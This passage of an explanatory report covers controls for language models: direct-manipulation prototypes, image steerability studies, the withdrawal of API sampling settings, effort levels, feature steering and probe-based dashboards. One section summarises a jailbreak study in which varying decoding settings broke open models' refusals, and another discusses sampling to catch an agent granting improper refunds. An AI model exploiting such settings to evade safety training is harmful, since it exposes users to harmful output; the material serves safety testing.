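In an earlier experiment, *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) compared a plain copy of ChatGPT with one that added direct manipulation. Both had the same prompt box and ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Twelve people who had written code and used ChatGPT before edited literary text, JavaScript code and vector images, which are drawings made of separate shapes.

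In DirectGPT, the user can select the word "ran" in a story and type only "synonym". The software sends the model the passage with a blank in place of the word, prompts it to fill the blank, and inserts only the answer, so the rest of the story can't change. To draw a line "from here to there", the user drags two points from the picture into the prompt. Each prompt then becomes a button, so the user can apply "synonym" to other words with a click.

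Participants were 50% faster and 25% more successful with DirectGPT. They wrote half as many prompts, and the prompts were 72% shorter, so they typed roughly a seventh as much.

The comparison is fairer than the one with Copilot, though it still tests several additions at once: selecting, dragging, reusable buttons, undo and a fixed view of the object. It is also evidence for combining pointing with language, as in Cohen, McGee and Clow's map test, since people kept typing prompts throughout. Participants relied on the new features mainly for specific, local changes, and selecting a shape doesn't help much with a change to the whole picture, such as turning it upside down.

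Direct manipulation has probably lost some of its advantage since then. GPT-3.5 often altered text it hadn't been asked to change. Stronger models do this less, so locking the rest of the passage matters less. But clicking on the third of five identical circles is still easier than describing it in words.

### A city in which prompts were faster

*A Hybrid GUI-LLM Interface Paradigm for 3D Scene Customisation* (Valadez, Avina and Signer, 2026) reports a different result on speed. Its 12 participants changed the look of a 3D model of a Tokyo district with about 15,000 buildings. They did four tasks with a graphical interface, four with prompts and four with both. The prompts went to Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small language model.

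| | Graphical | Prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 202 s | 135 s | 165 s |
| Preferred by | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Rated best for control by | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Participants took a third less time with prompts than with the graphical interface, yet 10 of the 12 ranked prompts last. Only four correctly said which interface had been fastest for them.

The tasks explain much of the speed. They were sentences, such as "Make all school buildings blue", so a participant could type nearly the same words as a prompt. Any experiment that states its goals in words gives participants much of the prompt in this way. The journalists had to rebuild a picture, so they first had to work out what to ask for.

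"All school buildings" is also a class of objects, and Cohen argued in 1992 that classes are easier to describe than to point at. The graphical interface didn't let people point at buildings. They built a rule from menus and text fields, such as "usage = school" and "colour = blue", then pressed a button to redraw the scene, which is closer to filling in a form than to direct manipulation. The researchers also paused the timer when the model returned a reply that the software couldn't read, so the times recorded for prompts leave out some of the time lost to failures.

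Practice narrowed the gap between the graphical interface and prompts. People who used the graphical interface in their first session took an average of 287 seconds per task, and those who used it in their third took 169. With prompts, the averages were 129 and 120 seconds. The difference fell from 158 seconds to 49, but each average comes from a different group of four or five people.

In a final task with no time limit, 10 of the 12 participants chose to use both methods, and none used prompts alone. They typically typed a prompt to get started, then adjusted the result by hand. Most of the journalists, by contrast, had started by hand and typed prompts later. Cartokit's menus guided them through the steps of making a map, whereas the 3D editor started with an empty rule, so a prompt was the quickest way to get something on the screen.

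### Reaching a picture that the model can make

With pictures, a failed attempt can mean that the model is unable to draw what the user wants, or that it could but the user can't get it to. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two:

shortfall = (best possible picture − best the model can make) + (best the model can make − what the user gets)

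Suppose someone's ideal picture is worth 10 points to her, the best one the model can produce is worth 8, and the one she ends up with is worth 5. Vafa and colleagues call the 2-point loss from the model's limits the *producibility gap* and the 3-point loss from the difficulty of steering it the *steerability gap*.

To measure steering alone, they had a model generate a picture and asked people to reproduce it with the same model. The first gap is zero because the model has already made that picture. In all, 277 people tried to match 554 pictures from ten image generators, with five prompts for each.

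Independent raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers also had a language model rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the target or any of the results. With as many tries as the people had, the model achieved 52% of their improvement from the first picture to the best one. With 20 tries, it achieved 87%. About half of what looks like learning to prompt may therefore come from making several attempts.

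Bad descriptions were only part of the cause, because the model often failed to follow descriptions that were good enough. In 54% of cases, raters thought a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model had made from it.

A smaller test with headlines gave similar results for five language models, and people's last attempts beat their first no more often than expected by chance. However, participants weren't allowed to use the new words in the target headline, a restriction ordinary users don't have.

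Vafa and colleagues then had participants choose between pictures instead of rewriting prompts. After one prompt, participants went through five rounds, each time seeing their current picture and two variants and choosing one of the three. The software made the variants by slightly changing the numbers from which the model builds the picture. One version had also learned from simulated users how large the changes should be at each stage. Five hundred people tested these methods on everyday pictures and on geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words.

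| | Everyday pictures: average gain | Ended closer to the target | Tile patterns: average gain | Ended closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing a variant | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing a variant of learned size | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The gains were measured with an automatic score of how similar two pictures look. Choosing among variants of a learned size more than doubled the improvement, without labels. Suggested labels were the most likely reason the text tools succeeded, but here people only had to recognise which picture was closer.

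Part of the advantage may come from how the comparison was set up. Someone choosing variants can always keep the current picture, but someone rewriting a prompt gets a new picture each time and is judged on the last one, even if an earlier one was better. A prompt box with a button for keeping the best picture so far would have been a stronger baseline. The experiment also ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small open model. The ten generators in the main test date from 2024 or earlier, so the 60% figure may well be lower for current ones.

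A slider can offer a similar choice by showing its results in advance. *GANSlider* (2022) describes a "filmstrip" slider, which displays preview pictures generated at several points along its range. *UniSlider* (2026) tries to space an image slider so that each step changes the picture by what looks like the same amount. In its evaluation, 25 observers dragged sliders back and forth and judged which of two methods was better and more evenly spread. They weren't trying to reach a picture they had in mind, so the evaluation didn't test whether even spacing helps people get what they want.

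### Small steps and lost progress

The participants who did badly with Copilot often asked for a whole map in one prompt. Others divided the job sensibly but still lost work after a single request. One had sized the power plants on a map by capacity and then asked for colours by category. Copilot added the colours but removed the sizes. Another had both datasets on the map, asked for a change in size and colour, and got a program that ran out of memory. When a simpler request then brought back only the legend, the participant said, "I've lost tether of that good progress."

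Each menu in cartokit covers one decision, so a person using it makes one decision at a time. Fourteen participants worked through the menus in order while rebuilding their map, so they didn't have to divide the task themselves. If a choice turned out badly, they undid it and kept everything else.

Some Copilot users tried to work in small steps by copying only the relevant piece of the new code into their program, or by telling Copilot to return just the part that set the colours. Experienced programmers said this was how they normally used other people's code. This approach requires knowing which pieces belong together, and two participants introduced new errors this way.

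The other designs protect earlier work in different ways. DirectGPT lets the model rewrite only the selected part, and choosing among variants keeps the current picture available. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025) describe a writing tool they built, with a chat window beside a document that both the user and the model could edit. In the first version, the model had to return the entire text to change one word, but in the second it could add, replace or delete a passage and leave the rest alone, much like the edits in cartokit.

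Their evidence on whether the shared document helps is weaker. They tried the first version on 23 visitors to a museum in Sydney, who wrote short science-fiction stories with either the full tool or the chat window alone. People with only the chat tended to say the AI had done most of the work, while people with the document more often said the story contained their own words. None of the differences in the survey was statistically significant. Of another 25 people who used the second version, 20 described it as very enjoyable, but there was no comparison group.

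### Noticing what the model got wrong

Small edits are easier to check only if people can see them. Several users of the second version of Ocampo and colleagues' tool complained that they couldn't tell which words the AI had changed and had to reread everything. One asked for a way to revert the AI's changes, although the tool already had an undo button.

Cartokit's menus let people check what the model had done, but not everyone caught its mistakes. One journalist asked for bands in steps of 0.25, saw the map change, and found from the menu that the model had only switched to bands of equal width. She guessed that the word "increment" had caused the mistake. Another participant asked the model to shade a layer by the Democratic lead. It used the total number of votes instead, and he didn't notice because the map looked plausible, even though the name of the selected column was on the screen.

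In the 3D-scene study, the model's output needed correcting in 33 of the 48 tasks that people did with prompts alone. They caught the error in 27 of these tasks and missed it in the other six, or one in eight of all 48. This is closer to a test of oversight than anything in the text-slider studies, although the researchers counted errors that arose on their own and did not plant any.

Participants who started with the graphical interface or with both methods caught 93% of the model's errors on average, while those who started with prompts caught 54%. Valadez and colleagues suggest that working with the controls first helps people understand the system well enough to judge what the model does. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), and practice is a simpler explanation. Participants who started with prompts did the prompt-only tasks in their first session, while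 everyone else had already practised on at least four tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give both groups the same amount of practice before testing them.

### What the coding agents of 2026 change

Copilot with GPT-5 was a leading tool when the map study began in August 2025. Before the sessions, Ziegler and colleagues pasted in their full description of each task, but this was not enough to produce the map. In July 2026 they tried again with Claude Code (using Opus 4.8), an agent that writes code, runs it and inspects the result. It rebuilt two of the three maps without help. It couldn't display the third map properly in its own browser, so it misjudged its work, and a researcher had to correct it with two further prompts.

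The three maps took 6 minutes 36 seconds, 11 minutes 30 seconds and 20 minutes 36 seconds. That is mostly slower than people with cartokit, but a journalist can do something else while an agent works. These results make the 50% failure rate with prompts alone out of date for tasks like these, and prompting may now take a person less effort than using the controls.

However, the agent received a picture of the finished map and a description written by the researchers, an advantage that most requests lack. The times do not include writing that description. Someone still deciding what her map should look like has no picture to provide. The ten-minute exploration task put people in this position, and the researchers did not repeat it with the agent.

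Ziegler and colleagues expect that a new study would give much the same results if its tasks were hard enough to need a person's help with every tool. That may be true, but it doesn't cover tasks that an agent can complete alone, which now include two of their three maps. For those tasks, the person only has to check the result. A map of total votes is just as easy to mistake for a map of the Democratic lead when a better agent draws it, and a panel that names the selected column would still help the person catch the error.

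## What AI companies let users and developers adjust

The designers of the experimental prototypes chose which controls to offer, but in commercial products the company that runs the model decides. Developers use the leading closed models through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send a prompt and a few settings and get text back. Temperature was for years the best known of these settings. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer accept it on many of their models, and have added settings for how much work a model does and how long its answers are.

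### What temperature does to accuracy and novelty

Many developers lower the temperature for accuracy and raise it for creativity. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested whether lowering it improves accuracy. They gave nine models multiple-choice problems from standard benchmarks and found no statistically significant difference in performance between temperatures of 0 and 1.

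The formula for temperature suggests why. If the right answer leads its only rival by 8 logits, its probability is above 99.9% at every temperature up to 1. If the wrong answer has that lead instead, lowering the temperature makes the mistake even more likely. Temperature matters when the candidates are close, and then a lower setting helps only if the higher-scoring answer is right.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the second habit in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, using stories written by a Llama 2 model. Stories written at higher temperatures tended to be slightly more novel, but the link with lower coherence was stronger. Turning up the temperature for a fresher story is therefore likely to make the story more muddled as well.

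Both studies predate most *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Low temperatures can degrade these models' output. DeepSeek recommended a temperature of about 0.6 for its open model R1, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. The developers of Qwen3, another open model, warned against greedy decoding in its reasoning mode for similar reasons. Google advises developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0, because lower values can cause loops or worse results on difficult mathematics. These are developers' recommendations rather than controlled comparisons, but they contradict the old rule that zero is the safe choice.

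### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers

Developers also set the temperature to 0 to get the same answer every time. The decoder then always takes the highest-scoring token, but the answers can still differ because the scores can vary slightly from one run to the next.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A company's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference in rounding is enough to swap their ranking, and all later text may then differ.

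Horace He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, asked an open Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When he rewrote the software so that the order of the arithmetic no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but it depends on how the company runs its servers, which customers can't adjust.

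Sometimes the setting never reached the model. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) explains that the company's software for building agents used to treat an explicit temperature of 0 as if the developer had left the field empty, so the default of about 1.0 applied. Developers who had asked for the least random output got the usual amount of randomness, with no error message.

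### Asking for variety in words

A prompt can sometimes produce more variety than temperature can. Suppose a model asked for a joke about coffee tells one joke 95% of the time and another 5% of the time at T = 1. If the model chose each joke in a single step, five requests would have about a 77% chance of returning the same joke every time. Doubling the temperature would reduce the more common joke's share to 81%, but the chance of five identical jokes would still be more than a third. A real joke takes many tokens, and the higher temperature makes the choice of each one more random, including those that make the joke work.

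*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) describes an alternative in which the user asks for, for example, five jokes in one response, each with its probability. Each joke becomes part of the model's input for the next, so the model is less likely to repeat itself. In creative writing, this produced results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly did. Factual accuracy and safety did not decline in the paper's other tests. The gain in diversity was larger for more capable models.

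The paper traces the sameness partly to training. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so training on their ratings concentrates the model's probability on typical answers. Asking for a distribution brings back some of the variety the model learned before this training. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below, say, 10%, a number in the prompt that works much like a setting. But the model writes these probabilities as text and doesn't read them from its internal probabilities, so "10%" is no more reliably calibrated than "formality: 5/7".

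Verbalized sampling needs no special access, and users can combine it with temperature where a company still offers that setting. It is usually better than temperature for getting several ideas to choose from. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how often the model gives a particular answer, because asking for a list changes the question the model is answering.

### How the sampling settings disappeared

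Anthropic narrowed its settings in steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, accepts temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to April 16, 2026, went further. On that model and later Opus models, Anthropic returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but its default. (Top-k limits the draw to a fixed number of the most probable tokens.)

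Anthropic then extended the restriction to other Claude models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* warn that the three settings can cause errors on Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October 2026. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the settings on those two models, released in November.

OpenAI's rules are harder to establish. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found no official list of which models support which settings. After comparing the documentation for several models, the user concluded that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 apparently didn't accept temperature or top-p, while GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 accepts these settings only when its reasoning is switched off.

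This makes one control depend on another. A second forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that if a developer sets a temperature and leaves reasoning unspecified, GPT-5.4 accepts the request and GPT-5.5 rejects it, because the two models have different defaults for reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no "off" setting among that model's reasoning levels. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many companies' models, found that OpenAI rejects temperature for GPT-6 Astra.

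| Model | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Either one, but not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 (2026) | Default values only |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | Developers should leave them out |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (2025) | Apparently not accepted |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | Accepted with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Temperature rejected |
| Google's Gemini models | Documented, but availability varies by model |
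| Open-weight models | Whoever runs the model can set them |

Google still lets developers adjust temperature and top-p. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes them as ways to control randomness and diversity, and notes that the available parameters may differ between models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change how it selects tokens, because that step happens in software on their own machine. A company that hosts the same model may still restrict those changes.

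Anthropic recommends prompting in place of the withdrawn settings and points out that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. It gives no reason for the withdrawal in its migration guides and doesn't mention the change in its announcement of Opus 4.7. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, one developer asked how others were replacing temperature 0 and argued that customers should have had a transition period.

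### Settings that are accepted and ignored

OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, accepts temperature, top-p and top-k for Opus 4.7 but ignores them instead of returning an error. Existing programs keep running, but developers may not realize that the settings no longer work. The text varies slightly from run to run anyway, so a developer who raises temperature from 0.2 to 0.9 may attribute the difference to the setting.

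Until June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its general reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. It did pass on a second setting, called verbosity, which changed Claude's effort despite its name.

This is an extreme case of the gulf of evaluation. A control that has no effect is especially hard to notice when outputs vary randomly, because the output changes whether or not the control works. To test it, a developer would have to collect many answers at two settings and compare how much they vary. Software could make this test unnecessary by reporting the settings the model actually used for each response.

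### Effort levels

The main new control is the *effort level*, a coarse setting for how much work a model puts into a response. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, called low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Higher levels generally bring more reasoning, tool use and checking, but take more time and money. OpenAI uses similar names and describes its setting as a limit on reasoning, with less reasoning giving faster responses and using fewer tokens.

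More reasoning effort doesn't help every task. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) that reasoning above the low level added little when GPT‑5 had to find facts in a long text, but added several percentage points on questions about scientific charts. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that "high" already provides most of the gain in capability, and that "max" often costs more than "xhigh" for only a small improvement.

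Too much effort can make an answer worse. According to an Anthropic training page for the public, a model may reach a correct answer, keep checking it and then abandon it. It may also do more than the user asked for. With too little effort, it may miss instructions or stop before the work is finished.

Developers can convey how much effort they want better with a control than with a prompt. On Fable 5.1, a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above, such a line didn't stop the model from reasoning, so Anthropic tells developers to delete it and lower the effort level.

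Developers who want shorter replies from Fable 5.2 should ask for them in the prompt, because changing the effort level barely affects length. Anthropic's general description of effort includes the text of the response among the things it affects, so a developer who relied on that description alone might lower the effort to get shorter emails. The emails would be about the same length, but the model would have put less thought into them.

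### Why the companies use names instead of numbers

Temperature can take any value in its range, while effort has a few named levels. Some earlier reasoning controls were also numeric. On Opus 4.6, a developer could limit the model's reasoning to, say, 10,000 tokens, but Opus 4.7 and later models reject that setting. Google also replaced token counts with named levels. According to Docker's guide for agent builders, Gemini 2.5 takes a token count of up to 24,576 or 32,768, while Gemini 3 takes "minimal", "low", "medium" or "high".

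A token count refers to a fixed amount of text, which a developer can convert into money. An effort level such as "medium" means only more than "low" and less than "high", and the company can change the amount of reasoning behind it. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the top two. The default also fell from high to medium, so a program that doesn't set an effort level runs one level lower on the newer model, though that level tends to involve more reasoning than it did on Opus 5.

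For this reason, Anthropic repeatedly tells developers to run an "effort sweep" with each new model, trying each level on their own tasks and comparing quality, time and cost. With five levels, a sweep takes five runs per task. A token limit between 1,024 and 32,768 has over 30,000 possible values, though a sensible developer would try only a few.

A named scale also suits an effort setting because a number, like the "5/7" that some formality sliders pass to the model, would suggest more precision than the setting has. A fixed allowance sets the same limit for easy and hard questions, whereas an effort level lets the amount of reasoning vary with the difficulty. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a model set to "low" will still reason about a sufficiently hard problem.

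Users and developers can't specify an amount between two levels or carry a setting from one company's models to another's. The available levels also differ among OpenAI's own models. OpenAI offers "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra but not on GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Verbosity and task budgets

With GPT-5, OpenAI separated length from effort by adding a *verbosity* setting, which can be low, medium or high and changes how long answers are by default. The setting also affects layout and coverage. In OpenAI's example, the model explains why the sky is blue in one short paragraph at "low", while at "high" it adds headings, bullet points and topics such as haze and the skies of Mars.

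If the prompt and the setting conflict, the model follows the prompt. A request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every verbosity level, though their length may vary. This makes the result easier to predict than with the steered chatbots that Bo and colleagues tested, where a typed request for luxury often had little effect on a model steered towards budget options. It also lets a developer set a default for thousands of users while each of them can still ask for something else.

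Anthropic added *task budgets* with Opus 4.7, for agents that work through many steps. The developer sets a total number of tokens for reasoning, tool use and the final answer, and a running countdown appears in the model's input. *Model Migration Guide*, a document for coding agents that update programs to Opus 4.7, describes the budget as a suggestion and gives its minimum as 20,000 tokens. If the budget is too small for the task, the model may do the work less thoroughly.

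The system enforces the older setting for maximum tokens, but the model has no information about it, so a response can stop mid-sentence. With a reasoning model, the response can stop before the answer begins, because the reasoning counts towards the same limit.

| Setting | Values | What it changes | Is it enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Named levels | Reasoning, tool use and checking | No, it shifts the model's behaviour |
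| Verbosity | Low, medium, high | Default length and detail | No, explicit instructions take precedence |
| Task budget | At least 20,000 tokens | How an agent spreads its work over a task | No, the model may exceed it |
| Maximum tokens | Any number up to the model's limit | Where a response is cut off | Yes |

On Opus 5.5, which costs $20 per million output tokens, a task budget of 128,000 tokens corresponds to about $2.56 of output. A manager can reason about that figure more easily than about a setting like "xhigh". But the budget doesn't guarantee that spending will stay within $2.56. If she must never exceed that amount, she needs an enforced limit, preferably along with a task budget so that the agent can finish before it reaches the limit.

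### Tone settings for the public

Most people never use an API, but the Claude app gives them some of the same control as developers. A menu beside the send button now includes effort levels, with one marked as the default (Anthropic). Higher effort uses up a person's usage limit sooner.

ChatGPT's settings deal with tone. In November 2025, OpenAI expanded its set of ready-made personalities, including "Friendly", "Professional" and "Quirky". A month later it added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Users can set each to more, less or default.

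These settings meet several of the conditions under which controls should work better than written instructions. The qualities they adjust are familiar, ordered and easy to recognise from a label. People usually want their choice to last beyond one conversation, and a setting saves them from repeating the request. The three positions are also easy to tell apart, which some of the people Drosos and colleagues interviewed worried would be difficult with sliders.

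But the project manager who wants this email a little less formal gets less help. A general warmth setting doesn't distinguish between Ms Okafor and an old colleague, and choosing "less" doesn't specify how much less. She would still have to type her request or edit the greeting. The labels also don't show whether warmth affects anything else. A user who chooses a warmer assistant may not want one that is more reluctant to point out a mistake, and she couldn't tell from a three-position menu if that happened.

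### Golden Gate Claude and paid feature steering

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered by changing its internal activations. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature in the model that was active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up in text or pictures, and they fixed this feature at a high value. The model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story.

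The demonstration showed that a direction found inside a large commercial model can change its behaviour in a way anyone can recognise. But it was a poor example of a useful control, because users could switch the steered model on but couldn't set the strength, and the bridge appeared in answers where users didn't want it. A score like the one in AxBench, which drops to zero when an answer ignores the question, would have penalised many of these replies.

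Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally, began offering feature steering as a service in December 2024. Developers could search for a feature by description and turn it up or down through an API called Ember. The service ran on open Llama models, so customers had to choose between this extra control and the strongest closed models, which followed instructions better.

Anthropic can access its own models' activations, but its current guides don't list feature steering as a setting. Developers change Claude's style through the prompt. This is consistent with the tests in which prompting usually matched or beat steering, but Anthropic hasn't said whether those results influenced its choice.

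### Sliders that a model makes for the task

Design tools have added more controls. Claude Design, which Anthropic released in April 2026, produces a web page, slide deck or other design from a prompt. The user can then edit text directly, comment on one element, or adjust settings such as spacing or colour with sliders that Claude has made for that design.

If the model writes a page in which a variable sets the space between the columns, such a slider can change that variable directly instead of sending a number back to the model. The page redraws at once, moving the slider back restores the old layout, and no other variable changes. This avoids the 15-second wait in DimSteer and the uncertain meaning of a number in a prompt.

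The approach combines the two sides of the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. The user delegates the choice of controls to a model, so designers don't have to keep adding sliders for every task, which Maes worried they couldn't do. Once the sliders exist, they behave as predictably as the ones in FilmFinder. The approach works for layouts because they consist of quantities such as widths and colours. Formality isn't a variable in an email, so a formality slider would still need a model to rewrite the text at each position.

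The user also depends on the model's choice of what to make adjustable. If it makes sliders for spacing and colour when the real problem is a confusing order of topics, she may spend her time on the spacing. She can ask for a different slider in words if she has noticed the problem.

### What the withdrawal of temperature proves

A company may remove a setting because it benefits few people, causes failures, or creates a safety risk, or because removing it serves the company commercially. Neither the decisions nor the documents show which of these reasons applied.

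Temperature plausibly has low value, since it does little for accuracy and prompts can do more for variety. The *Model Migration Guide* suggests replacing it with low effort and a tighter prompt for consistency, and with an instruction to vary the phrasing or propose several directions for creativity. Neither replacement is exact. Low effort changes how much work the model does, not how it samples tokens, so it can't make answers repeat word for word. The complaints show that some developers still valued the old setting.

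The warnings about loops at low temperatures support an engineering explanation. If a company trained a model to reason at one temperature, it may prefer to reject other values rather than handle complaints about failures at settings it never intended. Anthropic also withdrew several other low-level controls around the same time. Opus 4.7 rejects numeric reasoning limits and requests that supply the first words of the model's answer. Opus 5.5 rejects requests to turn reasoning off or to force the use of a tool. These changes look like a general move away from direct intervention in how a response is produced, but they don't show why Anthropic made them.

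There is evidence that sampling settings can affect safety. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2023) tried many decoding settings on each harmful request, which raised the share of harmful responses from 0% to more than 95% on some open models. Developers had tested the models' refusals mainly at default settings, and the refusals didn't hold at other settings. A company that accepts only the default settings has one configuration to test instead of many. However, the study used models from 2023, and better safety training may have closed much of the gap between default and other settings.

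A fourth possibility involves watermarks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now uses a secret key and the preceding words, instead of an ordinary random number, to choose between similarly suitable words. Someone with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. At temperature 0, the model makes no random choices, so the key has no effect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* accordingly warns that non-default sampling settings may make the watermark unreliable on six older models that still accept them.

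The dates neither confirm nor exclude this explanation. Opus 4.7 rejected the settings in April 2026, before the European Union's marking rules took effect in August, and Anthropic did not announce watermarks for that model's text until November. Anthropic has not linked the rejected settings to the watermarks. It may have planned ahead, or fixed sampling may have turned out to be convenient for watermarking.

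Commercial motives are even harder to assess. With fewer settings, companies have fewer combinations to support, and they sell more tokens when customers choose higher effort levels. But Anthropic also encourages customers to try lower levels, and it lowered the default on Opus 5.5. The companies that withdrew temperature haven't given up on adjustable controls, since they were adding effort levels, tone settings and generated sliders during the same period.

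### Was temperature ever a means of oversight?

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among its options and doesn't separately change its goals. If an email agent is already very likely to grant an improper refund, a temperature of 0 makes the refund more certain. If the agent is likely to refuse, a high temperature makes an improper refund more likely. An overseer therefore needs to know what the model tends to do to tell which setting is safer.

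Temperature is more useful for testing. Suppose an agent grants an improper refund in 1% of cases at the default setting. At temperature 0, it might never do so in a given situation, and a tester who used only that setting would miss the problem. With 100 independent samples at the default, she has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. With 300 samples, the chance is 95%.

A higher temperature could reveal the behaviour in fewer samples. If the refund depended on a single choice between two tokens, doubling the temperature would raise the refund's probability from 1% to about 9%, and 32 samples would give the same 95% chance of seeing it. This would show the tester that the behaviour is possible, but she would have to return to the default temperature to learn how often customers would see it. Outside testers can no longer do this on models that reject the temperature setting, though they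 can still take many samples at the default, which is slower and costs more.

Effort is more closely connected to oversight because it can change whether a model checks its work. Anthropic warns that on long agent tasks at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or to skip a search or a check. At high effort, Fable 5.2 has started additional agents to review its own work, which can account for a large part of the cost. A company that lowers the effort to save money may therefore also be removing a safeguard, although the choice appears in the menu as one between speed and thoroughness. Raising the effort doesn't replace permission settings, which separately control what an agent may do without asking.

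## Readouts and controls inside the model, used by auditors and users

Effort levels and tone settings let people influence a model without showing them anything about its internal state. Researchers with access to the activations can do both, often with the same list of numbers. A direction v that represents informality works as a *control* when software adds it to the activations h, as in steering. It works as a *gauge* when software measures how strongly it is present:

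reading = h · v

The dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. In the earlier example with the three greetings, h = (1, 0) and v = (−0.6, 0.6), so the reading is −0.6. Steering with α = 1 changes the activations to (0.4, 0.6) and the reading to 0.12.

A gauge addresses the gulf of evaluation because it can show something the text doesn't, while a control gives a person another way to change the result and so addresses the gulf of execution.

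Adding v always raises the reading along v, in this case by 0.72 for each unit of α, even if the email stays just as formal. A higher reading at the layer where v was added therefore doesn't show that the steering worked. Checking that requires looking at what the model does or using an independent measurement.

### TalkTuner: showing people what a chatbot assumes

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that showed ordinary users a chatbot's internal estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage confidence for each. Users could also click an arrow to set an attribute, for example to "male" at 100%, and the chatbot would rewrite its answer to match.

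The chatbot ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The researchers had no large set of real conversations labelled with users' attributes, so they had language models play users of known age, gender and so on, and generated 13,900 conversations. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that multiply the activations by a learned list of weights, w, and turn the total into a probability:

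p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h · w))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%.

The team trained one set of probes for reading and another for control. They trained the reading probes on activations at the end of an added, unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is". They trained the control probes on activations at the end of the user's own message, where the activations contain the information the model uses to answer.

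They compared the two sets as controls by using each to steer answers to 30 questions per attribute in opposite directions. GPT-4 then judged which answer suited which kind of user, where guessing would score 50%.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as a gauge, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy as a gauge, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
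| Success as a control, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Success as a control, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

For every attribute, the method that measured it more accurately was worse at controlling it, although the gap for socioeconomic status was only one question out of 30. AxBench showed the same pattern for averaged vectors.

The control could also change the chatbot's factual claims. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the control for the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

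Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, planned an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They used a plain chatbot for one task, the display alone for another and the full dashboard for the third. After six turns, the display matched what participants had reported about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

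A reading that was wrong about the user could still be useful. The display showed one man as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. The reading accurately reflected the model's assumption, which he needed to correct.

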